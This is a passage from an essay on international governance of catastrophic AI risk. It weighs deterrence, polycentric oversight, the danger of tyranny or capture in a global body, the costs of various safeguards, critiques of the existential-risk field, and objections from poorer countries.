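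Deterrence reduces the reward for racing without a treaty or a world authority. It does little to stop a small group that nobody has noticed, and it is a poor way to protect distant generations, because if it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, the chance of a breakdown within a century would be 63 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement, and they say the more stable forms of deterrence include verification and enforcement.

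### Many overlapping authorities

In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, the economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) questioned whether a global problem needs one global authority. She argued that climate policies adopted only at a global scale were unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and companies, and that countries would free ride on a single governing unit. She wanted many small and medium-sized units to try their own measures, share what they learned and monitor each other at every level.

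Several writers apply the idea to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that a system with many centres of authority is harder to capture, because anyone trying to manipulate it would have to overcome vetoes in several places. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate on existential risks and basic rights but experiment with different rules on other matters. AI governance is already dispersed to some extent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that it may emerge as a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes that new organisation as part of such a complex.

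Ostrom's approach suits climate change better than catastrophic AI, because a single developer could undo everyone else's restraint. It is more promising where several authorities oversee the same developer. Suppose a developer must satisfy a national regulator, an insurer and a foreign inspectorate, and each has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous system. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. But they will also block more safe systems. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe systems, together they reject about 27 per cent. Overlapping oversight also doesn't help with a developer that none of the authorities can reach.

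As long as only a few countries can build the most advanced AI systems, an agreement among them, good national laws and overlapping inspections might do most of what a global body could. The case for a body that covers every country grows stronger as more places become able to cause a catastrophe. None of these arrangements represents later generations, and a global body wouldn't either unless its founders designed it to.

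### How a global body could harm future people

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people who turn to world government to avoid global catastrophes may bring about something worse. In a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits this involves guesswork. The figure also covers futures in which nobody creates a world government by agreement, so his estimate would presumably be higher if somebody did.

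In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls after Mao died. People in both countries could also compare their lives with those of freer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, and AI could remove the problem of finding a successor to its leader. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could no longer escape a bad government by moving abroad.

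Most bodies proposed for AI would have far less power than a world government. An agency that counts chips, for example, would have no army and could not tax anyone. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that lasting tyranny would take several unlikely steps, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. But a body that controlled most of the world's chips and the only laboratory allowed to build the most powerful AI would already have much of what a tyrant would need.

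Whether a global body is worth the added risk of tyranny depends on how large the risk from AI is. Suppose the body would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, from 10 per cent to 5, but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.5 per cent to 3. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the combined risk falls from 10.5 per cent to 8. But if the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 1 per cent, halving it while adding the same risk of tyranny raises the combined risk from 1.5 per cent to 3.5. The answer also depends on moral views. Someone who thinks that extinction does no harm to the people it prevents from existing will see tyranny as the greater threat to future people, and may reject the body even in the first case.

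A global body could also do lasting harm without a tyrant. Bostrom describes world government as a "single point of failure", because a regime that fell under a harmful ideology or special interest might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. A world authority founded by well-meaning people in 1800, with permanent rules on labour, would quite possibly have protected slavery. People who set permanent rules for AI now might make a comparable mistake, for example about the moral status of digital minds, and leave their successors unable to correct it.

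Capture by powerful members is more likely than either of these, and could start on the first day. Leading states would supply most of the money and inspectors, and leading companies most of the expertise. They could write safety rules that only they could afford to meet, which would protect their position whether or not the rules made anyone safer.

Another weakness of a single international project is that no rival could expose its errors. If every researcher relied on the same flawed safety method, they might all miss the same fault. But competition corrects such mistakes only when people survive them, and more projects mean more chances of an irreversible accident. Separate teams could check the project's work without building systems of their own, but only if their jobs did not depend on its leaders.

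### Safeguards and what they cost

Designers can make a global body less dangerous, but each protection also makes it easier for someone to obstruct or evade restraint.

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Cost in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow mandate, for instance only training runs above a set size | A body that takes over unrelated areas of life | The danger may move to smaller runs or new methods that the mandate does not cover |
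| Control shared among several states | Capture by one member | Members can block inspections or penalties |
| A sunset clause, which ends the body's powers unless members renew them | One generation's values becoming permanent | A single failed vote can end the protection |
| A right of exit | Members trapped under an abusive authority | A state can leave in order to race |
| Emergency powers kept in reserve | Constant surveillance in ordinary times | Whoever seizes the body later inherits the machinery |

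Bostrom's argument favours a narrow mandate. He wants institutions that can settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation, but he says they need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. He also accepts that a surveillance system would make oppression more likely even if officials rarely used it, because it would be hard to dismantle if bad leaders came to power.

How often shared control blocks urgent action depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose seven members vote on an urgent inspection, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving it. If the vote has to be unanimous, it succeeds only 48 per cent of the time. If five votes are enough, it succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and no single member can order or prevent an inspection. The United States and China would probably still demand vetoes, which the draft treaty to halt superintelligence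 already allows.

Future people need both protection from catastrophe and the freedom to change their minds, and sunset clauses bring these needs into more direct conflict. If members vote every ten years on whether to renew a body, and each vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the body has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five votes. Members could let the power to punish expire but continue inspections, so that they would at least see a new race begin. A right to leave with a year's notice similarly gives the other members time to respond, but the notice helps only if the departing state can't finish a dangerous system within that year.

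### Who defines the risk and the remedy

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a small and unrepresentative group has defined existential risk for everyone else. They say this group takes a "techno-utopian approach", believing that humans should explore becoming something more than human, that more total well-being is always better, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90 per cent were men. Much of the field's money comes from very rich donors, and its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

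Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry about what happens when institutions act on it. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so it puts a billion years in which people live well and fairly in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. A global body that adopted this definition might feel bound to push through a dangerous AI system to save humanity from stagnation. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against catastrophe will do more harm than good.

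Their remedies are to separate the study of catastrophes from theories about which futures are best, to bring in a wider range of researchers, and to let the public deliberate about which risks to take. An AI body could partly do this by defining its task as preventing mass death and the permanent loss of political freedom, which people with very different philosophies oppose. It could also ask a citizens' assembly for advice on how much delay to accept.

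Two replies weaken the objection as a case against a global institution. First, a few company heads and governments already decide how much risk everyone bears, because they choose when to build more capable systems. Refusing to create an international body leaves that power with them. Second, the interests of people alive now already justify some restraint, without relying on the techno-utopian approach. The objection is strongest against restraint lasting decades, which does depend on contested views about future people.

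### The objection from poorer countries

Countries with no advanced AI companies have a different reason to be suspicious of an agreement that stops development now. It would leave the United States and China with the best systems, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Poorer countries also have the most to gain from better medicine and faster growth, so the same delay may cause more deaths there. They would have little influence over the terms. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI.

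An agreement could limit the most dangerous new systems while still letting people everywhere use existing AI for teaching, farming and medicine. An unrestrained race might widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because the winner could gain power over every other country. A global catastrophe would also kill people in poor countries, who had done nothing to cause it.

These answers are convincing only if the benefits arrive. The nuclear powers promised to hold disarmament talks, and more than fifty years later they still have their weapons. Poorer countries would have good reason to ask for access to computing power and AI services before they signed, along with votes that the leading states could not override. But supplying chips to many more countries would give inspectors more places to watch. Providing services from foreign data centres instead would make the chips easier to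 monitor, but the recipients would depend on whoever ran those centres.

### Whether governments would ever accept enforcement

These questions may not matter if states will never accept an enforced global agreement. In *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (2024) argues that game theory and the study of politics give strong reasons to expect no such agreement on climate change, because at least some states will do better by refusing to cut emissions. The only feasible solution he sees is an energy source so cheap that its owner would not mind if everyone else used it without paying. He has little hope that fusion power will arrive in time.

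The equivalent for AI would be a safety method so cheap and effective that every developer adopted it out of self-interest, without an institution forcing them to. But nobody can count on such a method any more than on cheap fusion, and one that only partly worked might encourage states to race.

Rosenberg's pessimism applies only partly to AI. Climate policy requires sacrifices from nearly every country, whereas restraint on the most advanced AI could begin with two. He also expects people to survive a bad climate and recover over several centuries, as Europe did after 1315. Plague alone killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, but its cities had regained their numbers by the sixteenth century. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody to recover, so even selfish governments would have a stronger motive to agree if they believed in the danger.

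A government that shares Rosenberg's view can still regulate its own companies, pay for safety research and keep talking to its rivals, since none of these requires a global enforcer. But it should not accept a long and costly unilateral pause merely in the hope that an enforced agreement will follow.
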